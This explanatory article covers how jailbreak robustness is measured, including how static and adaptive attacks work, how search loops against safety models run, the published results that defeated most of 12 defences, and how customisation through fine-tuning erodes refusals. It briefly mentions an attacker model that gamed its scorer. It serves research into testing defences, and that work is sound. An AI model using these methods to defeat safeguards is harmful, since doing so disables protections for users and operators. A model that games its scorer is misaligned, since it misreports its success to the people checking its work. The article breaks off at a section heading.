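# Jailbreak robustness of fine-tuned language models: static and dynamic attacks, and vendor safety models

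## What do jailbreak, fine-tuning and safety model mean?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak robustness is how well a model, or a product built around one, withstands such attempts. Developers defend against jailbreaks mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by adding a safety model (also called a guard or guardrail model), a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Both defences can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate.

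Robustness is hard to measure because both models and attacks vary. Many models in use differ from the ones their original developers tested, because companies have trained them further for their own purposes. Some testers use static attacks, which are prompts fixed in advance, while others use dynamic attacks, which search for prompts that work on the particular model being tested.

### How developers build a chat model

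A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, and an algorithm improves the model's predictions by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that post-training deals with this problem.

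Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions paired with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. Training changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts, unlike the effect of an instruction typed into a prompt.

Preference optimisation comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, without a reward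 model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

The later training stages are much smaller than pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Pretraining covered 2.8 trillion tokens and took about 28 days on 128 specialised chips. For instruction tuning, the team cut a pool of more than ten million examples to fewer than 100,000, and for DPO it built just over 100,000 preference pairs. Other developers use more data and more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes two further stages between pretraining and instruction tuning, and a round of reinforcement learning after the preference stage.

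### Where refusals come from

Refusing is mostly a product of post-training. The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests goes by the name of safety fine-tuning, and in its simplest form it is instruction tuning in which the "good answer" to a harmful request is a refusal. A model that trained on nothing else would soon refuse too much, so developers mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

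loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

Each loss is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Raising it puts more emphasis on safety but may make the model less useful.

Developers can also use preference pairs to train a model to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples several answers from the model for each harmful prompt. When these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the pipeline marks the refusal as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. Li and colleagues compared refusals written by people with refusals the model generated under a special instruction. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and damaged other abilities, so the team used the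 model's own refusals.

Safety data can be a small share of post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the post-training mixture of Olmo 3, with 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mixture, supplied 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

A refusal learned in this way is a statistical tendency rather than a fixed rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that, as a result, a model may not refuse inputs that its safety training did not cover but that it can easily understand. The tendency is stored in the model's weights, so any later training that changes the weights could also change the tendency.

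### Two senses of fine-tuning, and LoRA

"Fine-tuned" can describe two different kinds of model. NIST defines fine-tuning as adapting a pretrained model to specific tasks or a particular domain. A hospital that trains a chat model on radiology reports is doing this, and the result is a customised model, which had its safety training before its specialisation. Safety fine-tuning instead trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The claims that fine-tuning weakens safeguards and that it strengthens them can therefore both be true if they refer to different kinds of training. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning both as an attack, in which someone trains a model on harmful examples, and as a defence, in which the examples are safe. Customisation also differs from deliberately removing refusals, because the developer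 only wants the model to do some job better.

Either sort of training may update every weight in the model. That takes a great deal of memory, because the training software must store extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way round this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Suppose the weights of one layer form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA introduces two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the layer then computes with

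W + BA

apart from a scaling factor. The number r, the rank, is small, often 8 or 16. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 8, B and A have 65,536 between them, about 0.4% as many. The developer can keep the correction as a small separate file or add it permanently to W.

LoRA limits which numbers training can change but does not determine what the model learns. *Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that memory-efficient methods in general address a different constraint from preference training. A developer can use LoRA to specialise a model in contract law or to make it refuse more. Freezing the weights W does not guarantee that the model will keep its refusals, because its behaviour depends on the sum W + BA.

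### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the system's primary user tries to get around restrictions on its output. Prompt injection, in the narrower sense that NIST calls indirect, comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, email or document. The model reads them while working for someone else, who is often the victim. This attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A model could refuse every harmful request from its users and still follow malicious instructions in a file.

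People often confuse "prompt injection" with "jailbreaking". In a post entitled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The confusion affects how one should read statistics. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which also describes jailbreaks. It puts the success rate at about half when attackers have ten tries. That figure is useful for attacks in general, but it gives no separate rate for jailbreaks.

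### Where a harmful exchange can stop

A chat product can stop a harmful exchange at three points. First, a safety model can check the user's prompt and block it before the chat model runs. If the prompt passes, the chat model may refuse. If the chat model answers, a safety model can check the answer and replace it with a stock refusal before the user sees it.

A filter on the prompt saves computation by blocking harmful requests before the chat model answers, but it has to recognise them however the user has disguised them. A filter on the answer can catch plainly harmful output even when the prompt looked innocent, but only after the model has generated it. Some guards instead monitor the chat model's internal activity as it runs, which requires access that outside customers of a hosted model seldom have.

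*SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines a successful attack as one in which the guard allows the exchange and the model still produces a harmful answer. Layers of defence help because an attacker has to get past all of them with the same attempt. They help less if they fail on the same prompts, and NIST cautions that the failures of detection systems may be correlated with those of the models they monitor.

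### Attack success rate, detection rate and false positive rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts or answers that a safety model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Wang and colleagues report the "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks a safety model lets through, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

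Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 100 jailbreak prompts, each with a different harmful request, and 100 harmless prompts. A filter checks the prompts but not the answers. It flags 70 of the jailbreak prompts and 4 of the harmless ones. Of the 30 jailbreak prompts that get through, the model refuses 18 and answers 12. The judge finds 9 of the answers harmful and the other 3 too vague to be useful.

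| Rate | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (filter) | 70 of 100 jailbreak prompts flagged | 70% |
| False positive rate (filter) | 4 of 100 harmless prompts flagged | 4% |
| ASR (filter and model together) | 9 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests | 9% |

If the operator replaces the chat model with a customised version that refuses only 5 of the same 30 prompts, and the judge finds 22 of the 25 answers harmful, the ASR rises from 9% to 22%. The detection rate stays at 70% and the false positive rate at 4%, because the filter's decisions on the same prompts don't depend on the chat model. ASR therefore measures whatever was attacked, whether a bare model or a whole system, while the detection rate measures only the filter. The same is true for a filter on answers if the tester gives it a fixed set of answers to label. If each model under test generates new answers, the filter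 labels different material each time, and its detection rate may change as a result.

A system's ASR also has to be measured by testing its parts together, because one cannot calculate it from their separate rates. Suppose the original model, with no filter, gives harmful answers to 40 of the 100 requests, and the filter misses 30 of the 100 prompts. If the filter's misses were unrelated to the model's weak points, one would expect about 12 successes (40% of 30). But the 30 missed prompts might include none of the 40 that work on the model, or all 30 might be among them, so the true ASR could be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

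The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester picks, since a filter that reacts to alarming words will rarely flag questions about cooking. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations.

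ASR also counts successful requests, not successful attempts, so it tends to rise with the number of attempts per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The first figure came from the best-scoring of 392 sampled answers per request, the second from a single answer. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence that the first method is better. They also took 160 requests with no jailbreak, for which an earlier study had reported an ASR of 31% on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 samples per request, a very random sampling setting and a slightly different judge, they got 83%. Some of those requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult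 dating apps), which inflates both numbers.

Judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues tested six automatic judges on 300 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. A string-matching rule agreed with the experts' majority in 56.0% of cases, the lowest rate, and a large language model with a suitable prompt agreed in 90.7%, the highest. The string-matching rule wrongly marked 64.2% of the acceptable cases as jailbreaks. Two of the six judges were safety models. When a safety model acts as a judge, its errors distort the test score. In a product, the same errors would let harmful material through or block harmless material.

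Even a judge with a respectable overall accuracy can make equally robust systems look different. If a is the true share of successful attacks, the ASR that a tester should expect to record is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × a + (share of harmless answers it wrongly marks) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 16% of harmless ones as harmful, so the recorded ASR is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly marks 30%, so the recorded ASR is 60%. They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for every model and attack they compare, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

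## What makes an attack static or dynamic?

A dynamic attack, which many researchers call adaptive, uses the target model's responses, scores or gradients to adjust its prompts, while a static attack sends the same prompts whatever the target does. The same prompt can count as either, because one that a search found against one model becomes static when someone sends it to another.

How elaborate a prompt looks is a poor guide to whether the attack is static or dynamic. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) separate template-based attacks, which rely on a predefined structure, from generative attacks, which build the prompt as they go. They describe generative attacks as more flexible but say they often take more resources to run. However, their template group includes methods that refine a template using feedback from the target. These methods are dynamic, even though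 the resulting prompt looks like a template.

### From a plain request to a conversation

| Attack | What it uses from the target | Main cost | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Nothing | One query | Static |
| Fixed template around the request | Nothing | Writing the template once, then one query | Static |
| Transferred prompt | Nothing (the search ran on another model) | The original search, then one query | Static |
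| Prompt refined against the target | Its answers, scores or gradients | From a few queries to hundreds of thousands | Dynamic |
| Scripted conversation | Nothing | One query per turn | Static |
| Conversation that reacts to the answers | Each answer | One query per turn, plus a person or model to write the next message | Dynamic |

Transferred prompts take little effort to reuse, but they tend to understate what an attacker could do because the search that produced them wasn't run against the defence. Chao and colleagues point out that when prompts from attacks on an undefended model are used against a defended one, their success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case.

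Conversations can be static or dynamic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the company's report on how it tested the model, describes a change in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The older tests scored a response within a fixed dialogue. The newer ones use simulated users, and the conversation depends on the model's answers, so two models may end up in quite different exchanges.

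Some attacks have features of both types. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrites each harmful request in a persuasive style. The wording is new for each request, but it doesn't depend on the target's answers, so the attack behaves like a static one.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared these approaches on recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Six fixed templates, including encodings and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacker model writes several variants and develops the most promising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

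Those rates have different denominators because each request was tried with six templates but only one tree search. This doesn't explain the gap, since even if every template success had fallen on a different request, the templates would have worked on only about 1.0% and 0.2% of requests. One-shot persuasion, however, came close to tree search against Fable 5.1, succeeding on 7.6% of requests compared with 8.8%. It had succeeded on 3.0% against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against the earlier Fable 5. Searching adds little when a model has a broad weakness for one style of request.

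### Fixed prompt collections and how they age

Some public collections list harmful requests, which testers can send as they are or use as goals for an attack. Others contain finished jailbreak prompts.

AdvBench (2023) is a widely used but repetitive list of harmful requests. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 24 queries about bombs, and many researchers now use a 50-request subset without the near-duplicates. HarmBench (2024) covers a wider range of harms and also includes implementations of attacks. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and Chao and colleagues wrote the other 55. Because of this overlap, good results on all three are not fully independent evidence. JailbreakBench also stores finished prompts from several attacks, with the model's answers and the number of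 queries each attack made. Many of these prompts came from searches, so sending them to a new model is a transferred attack.

Jailbreak prompts written in advance can soon stop working on newer models. Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions. One popular role-play template from the web had an attack success rate of 99% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but 0% on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, though it still reached 100% on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the study. Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions without a template, so the template made refusal more likely, probably because the model had learned to recognise it. A tester who relied on that template would therefore have overestimated Llama 3's robustness.

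The four methods in that study that used gradients or scores to revise their prompts were steadier and never fell below 40% on any model they could attack. On Llama 3.1, however, the lowest of the four scored 40%, only one point above the 39% for the plain questions. The question set includes the hardly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

Prompt collections also lose value because developers can see them. In *GuardVal*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn of "false safety", where a model refuses a test prompt because its training data included similar text. They add that a published benchmark stays the same while developers tune their models, so a better score may reflect familiarity with the benchmark rather than a defence that generalises.

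Even without such leakage, a test can become too easy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. The card for GPT-5.6 uses a harder set, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This set leaves some room to measure improvement, but its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, and it may miss failures that are new in GPT-5.6.

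The lists of requests remain useful as goals. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) uses two fixed sets, JailbreakBench and HarmfulQA, as starting points in a search for more dangerous versions of their requests.

### What the attacker can see

A search needs some signal from the target, and the available signal depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define three levels:

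- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states. The attacker can also compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.
- With score-only access, the attacker can send prompts and see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, but not its weights.
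- With text-only access, the attacker sees just the final answer, as an ordinary user does.

An attacker with more access to a model can use more methods, but the resulting attack is not necessarily better. Gradients are suited to continuous quantities, but a prompt is made of separate tokens, and changing one word can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable for this reason and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

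Gradient attacks are also slow. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), optimises a string of tokens that the attacker appends to the request. The standard version uses a 20-token string and tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, which takes 256,000 model evaluations. By contrast, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) limited PAIR, an attacker-model method, to nine answers from the target per request.

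Query counts leave out some of the work an attack requires. The JailbreakBench leaderboard lists a score-based random search that needed an average of 25 queries against a defended Llama 2 7B, but the search started from strings that earlier searches had found. Nguyen and colleagues note that two attacks with equal numbers of answers may need very different amounts of computation, since gradient calculations and helper models add to the total.

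### The search loop

People first wrote jailbreak prompts by hand, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the later move to automated search. Nasr and colleagues argue that nearly all dynamic attacks, including those by people, follow the same loop. The attacker proposes one or more prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising and updates the search before trying again.

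| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Use gradients to choose token swaps | Measure how probable the wanted answer has become | Keep the best swap | Insert it and recompute the gradients |
| Genetic search | Mutate or combine earlier prompts | Rate the target's responses | Keep strong and varied prompts | Refill the pool |
| Attacker model | Have a model write a new prompt | Have a judge model rate the answer | Keep the most promising lines | Show the attacker model the answer and rating |
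| Reinforcement learning | Sample prompts from an attacker model | Turn the response into a reward | Compare rewards across attempts | Adjust the attacker model's weights |
| Human testers | Write or edit a prompt | Read the response or see a test result | Pick the most promising idea | Change strategy |

The categories overlap. In Nasr and colleagues' genetic search, a language model wrote the mutations, eight at a time. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, and the program kept good prompts of different lengths and styles so the pool wouldn't fill with copies of one idea. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

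A graded score can show that one failed prompt came closer to succeeding than another, which gives the search a direction. With only pass or fail results, the search is close to random guessing until a prompt succeeds.

An attacker model that only reads earlier answers keeps what it learns in its context and loses it when the run ends, whereas reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in its weights. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an attacker model that had five rounds to improve a prompt in each session and 32 sessions per example. The training algorithm updated the model's weights across sessions. They also gave the model the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

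Any automatic score only approximates real success, so a search may find attacks that score well without succeeding. In one experiment, the attacker model learned that repeating a string many times raised its score, because language models tend to continue repetition. The higher score was not useful for judging the defence. Nasr and colleagues manually checked the attacks scored as successful for such errors.

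Searches can also get stuck. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker model relying on direct feedback tended to produce near-repeats, so they added a step that measures how much its output changes between rounds and pushes it in a new direction when the changes become small. A search might therefore fail because the target model is robust or because the search was poor.

Zhang and colleagues also note that if each model is tested with prompts made specially for it, one may score worse than another because its prompts happened to be harder. A static test avoids this by giving every model the same prompts, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But it cannot show what happens when an attacker reacts.

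### Average success and best result

The two kinds of test also calculate different quantities. Suppose there are n harmful requests, g₁ to gₙ. Let M(x) be the model's answer to prompt x, and let J be 1 if the judge decides that the answer fulfils the harmful request and 0 if not. A static test with one prompt xᵢ per request measures

static ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ J(M(xᵢ), gᵢ)

This is the average success over a fixed set. A dynamic test with a query budget of k measures

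dynamic ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ≤ₖ J(M(xᵢ,ₜ), gᵢ)

Here xᵢ,ₜ is the prompt on try t, which may depend on the results of all earlier tries. The maximum is 1 if any of the k tries works and 0 if they all fail. The attacker therefore gains both the ability to adapt and more chances.

Suppose the attacker learns nothing, and each try succeeds independently with probability p. The probability of at least one success in k tries is then

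1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all of them fail. With p = 2%, ten tries give an 18% chance of success. A hundred tries give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect without a jailbreak. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and none succeeded when they took one answer per request. They then sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, at a common default setting for randomness. The success rate was 50% of requests when scored by a judge model for whether the answers were specific and convincing, and 100% when scored by a keyword rule based only on refusal phrases.

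Some of that rise may come from judging errors, since each extra answer is another chance for a mistake. A judge that marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 independent harmless answers. The 100% result from keyword matching is especially doubtful, because the answers included incoherent and unrelated text.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-k result for a new jailbreak first show that the jailbreak beats repeated sampling of the plain request. Unequal budgets can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on Vicuna, a method that rewrites the request led a fixed fictional template by 32 percentage points when the method had up to 25 answers per request and the template had one. When each had at most five answers, the template led by 50 points. The change also reduced the rewriting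 method from five separate searches to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

#### Why real tries are not independent

The formula works best for one request, one prompt and random sampling. If the model runs deterministically, the same prompt always produces the same answer, so repeating it achieves nothing. In a search, each prompt depends on earlier results. The chance of success may rise as the prompts improve, or stay near zero if the search keeps trying variants of the same bad idea. Franco found that the first step of the tree search accounted for just over half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that the attack succeeded on the easier requests early and the remaining ones were harder.

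Requests also differ in difficulty, so the average p isn't enough to predict the ASR after repeated tries. If every request has a 2% chance of success per try, the expected ASR after 100 independent tries is about 87%, the highest possible for an average of 2%. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the expected ASR is about 49%. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries.

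Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this with data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. The formula described individual prompts well. Averaged over all the prompts, though, success on most models rose more slowly and followed

−log(ASR after k tries) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that vary by model. The reason was a tail of prompts with tiny chances of success, which held back the average long after the others had succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt eventually worked on it within the budget, so it had no such tail, and its ASR rose faster.

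The spread in the chance of success across requests can change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues made sampling from Llama 2 models more random, the success rate for single answers stayed at roughly 20%, except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers increased. More requests now had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and 49 tries were enough to exploit it.

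An attacker may instead care about reliability. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. The expected ASR is then the average of pᵏ over the requests, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 50% for every request, two attempts give an expected ASR of 75% when any success counts and 25% when both must succeed. The 75% figure is the relevant one for a harm that needs only one bad answer.

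### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, provided the main demonstration that static results can mislead. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had used fixed prompts or fairly weak searches and reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and their success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

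Three of the defences add or rearrange instructions in the prompt. The team attacked two of these with genetic search and human testers, and the third with reinforcement learning and gradient search. Three other defences train the model to resist attacks. The team attacked two of them with reinforcement learning and one with genetic search and human testers. It used genetic search and human testers against all four detectors. The last two defences rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The team attacked one with reinforcement learning and the other with genetic search and human testers. All the defences failed, though one detector held out somewhat better.

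Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks, one that optimises a protective prompt and one that trains the model. Reinforcement learning attacks on the protective prompt reached an ASR of 98% on HarmBench, and gradient search reached 96%. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection, mostly in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The study therefore provides strong evidence about how to test defences in general, but much less direct evidence about jailbreaks than readers might infer from its headline number.

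The AgentDojo results allow a fairly direct comparison between static and dynamic attacks on the same models. With no added defence, a static attack using one standard template succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35% against Llama 3.3 70B and none against GPT-5 Mini, which would have looked immune on this test alone. Genetic search, a dynamic attack, succeeded in 100%, 100% and 75% of cases respectively. When genetic search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13, 14 and 58.

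The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios where the team could compare people with genetic search, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. In some challenges fewer than 1% of submissions worked, but the defence still counted as having failed because one participant's success was enough.

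Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each original paper's evaluation procedure, so tasks and definitions of success varied, and they chose different attacks for different defences. An ASR of 95% on one defence and 75% on another therefore does not establish that the second is stronger. A failed attack also cannot prove that a defence is robust, since a better attack may exist.

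A more basic objection is that the researchers assumed an attacker with large computing resources. They did so to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. This is normal in computer security, but few chatbot users will train an attacker model by reinforcement learning or study the paper behind the chatbot's defence. A 98% attack success rate under those conditions doesn't estimate the share of harmful requests that succeed in everyday use. A defence that stops casual attempts may reduce harm even if an expert can defeat it.

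The objection is weaker when attacks require few resources. Many of the successful genetic searches needed only tens of queries to the target, although each also required calls to a capable model to write and rate prompts. Franco's tree search used text-only access and, when it succeeded, usually did so within a step or two. Searches that require many resources can also matter to ordinary users, because one person can run the search and publish the prompt, which others can reuse as a static attack until the developer blocks it.

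## How does customising a model change its resistance to jailbreaks?

Customising a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The effect depends on the data and the training method. In some experiments it is too small to measure, and in others the customised model answers most harmful requests. Researchers have studied this mainly with plain requests and static attacks, and less often with dynamic attacks.

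### Plain harmful requests

Researchers can test whether customisation has weakened a model's refusals by sending it harmful requests, without a jailbreak, before and after. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, did this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They used LoRA to train each model on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, in versions that leave out safety-related questions. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and the team repeated it with five random seeds, which control the randomness in training. They saved 150 models in total, including those from a control experiment.

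The test used 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ten in each of 44 categories, and an automatic judge marked whether each answer gave substantial help. Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised the share of requests that both models fulfilled, but the exact share varied with the random seed. The largest spread was among Llama versions trained on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

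It is unclear how much safety training these models had before fine-tuning. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions whose names lack the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral use for their chat models. If they were base models, fine-tuning may have taught them to answer questions, including harmful ones, and the rise would be weak evidence that it removed an existing tendency to refuse.

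In the control experiment, the team trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. Harmful compliance rose far less than it did with the datasets' original answers, and it fell after one epoch on the Dolly questions. LoRA training by itself therefore did little damage, and most of the damage came from the new content or style of the original answers.

Models sometimes fulfilled a request without giving a seriously harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' answers to hate-speech requests and found that one reply counted as fulfilling a request for insults was almost inoffensive. After training on Dolly, Mistral's compliant answers became more toxic on average, while the toxicity of Llama's changed little even though it complied more often.

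OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after the team customised it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or when the model runs. Customers who customise a hosted model may therefore get different results from people who train open weights themselves.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started from models that had definitely had safety training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They trained them on Alpaca and sent them plain requests from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The results for Llama were:

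| Training | ASR | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The training that produced the 75.4% figure also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 13 points. After 5,000 examples, the fully trained model scored close to chance. Few companies would release a model in that state, so these rows overstate the risk of customising a model competently.

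The LoRA rows are more realistic. Training on 100 examples did no harm, but training on 5,000 raised the ASR to 44.8% while general knowledge fell by only about three points. A developer who checked only the model's general abilities would probably have missed the problem. Qwen's ASR rose much less, from 7.3% to 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

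### Fixed jailbreak prompts

In 2024, the networking and security company Cisco reported a widely quoted test of static jailbreaks. The test compared Llama-2-7B with three versions specialised in biomedicine, finance and law, using 250 queries from a published jailbreak benchmark. The team scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. The original model scored above 1 on 1.6% of queries, and the specialised versions did so on 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6%.

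These percentages correspond to 4 answers out of 250 before customisation and 66 to 69 after it. Cisco said the customised models were over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response, but that number is a ratio of odds (harmful answers divided by other answers). The share of answers that were harmful rose about 17-fold.

The comparison is only fair if the specialised models and the control came from the same safety-trained model. Cisco calls the specialised versions "chat models" but the control a "foundation model", which could mean the base version of Llama 2. AdaptLLM's model card, *Adapting LLMs to Domains via Continual Pre-Training (ICLR 2024)* (2023), states that the chat models came from LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, which had safety training, and that the non-chat models in the same family came from the older LLaMA-1. The control was almost certainly the chat version too, since it understood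 nearly every query but gave harmful answers to only 1.6%, and a base model has no trained refusals. The comparison was therefore probably fair, though Cisco's labels do not confirm this.

According to the model card, users should also keep a particular system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that directs the model to avoid harmful content. Cisco does not say whether it used this prompt. Leaving it out could have made the specialised models seem less resistant to jailbreaks than they would be in recommended use.

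The training was also heavier than most customisation. *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension* (Cheng, Huang and Wei, 2023) describes the method as continued pretraining on specialist texts that are turned into reading-comprehension exercises and mixed with general instructions. Training a small LoRA adapter on a company's support tickets is much milder. Cisco also used the test to promote a product that checks customised models. The test is useful as an early warning about three particular models, but not as an estimate for customised models in general.

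Later work on cybersecurity models found even larger changes. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduced 54,928 instructions and answers on subjects such as malware and phishing. Models trained on them scored up to 92.5% on a cybersecurity exam but became less resistant to every attack tested. ElZemity, Arief and Li repeated the test on four models with garak, which sends fixed sets of probes (*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, 2025). In garak's "prompt injection" category, failure rates rose from 8–10% to 63–72%.

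That category mixes jailbreaks with instructions hidden in other text, so it gives no separate jailbreak rate. Unlike the harmless Alpaca data, the training data here describe attacks step by step, though without working code, and so train the model to explain things it might otherwise refuse to explain. The result applies to security firms that train on such material, but much less to a firm that trains on, say, password advice.

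### Attacks built against the customised model

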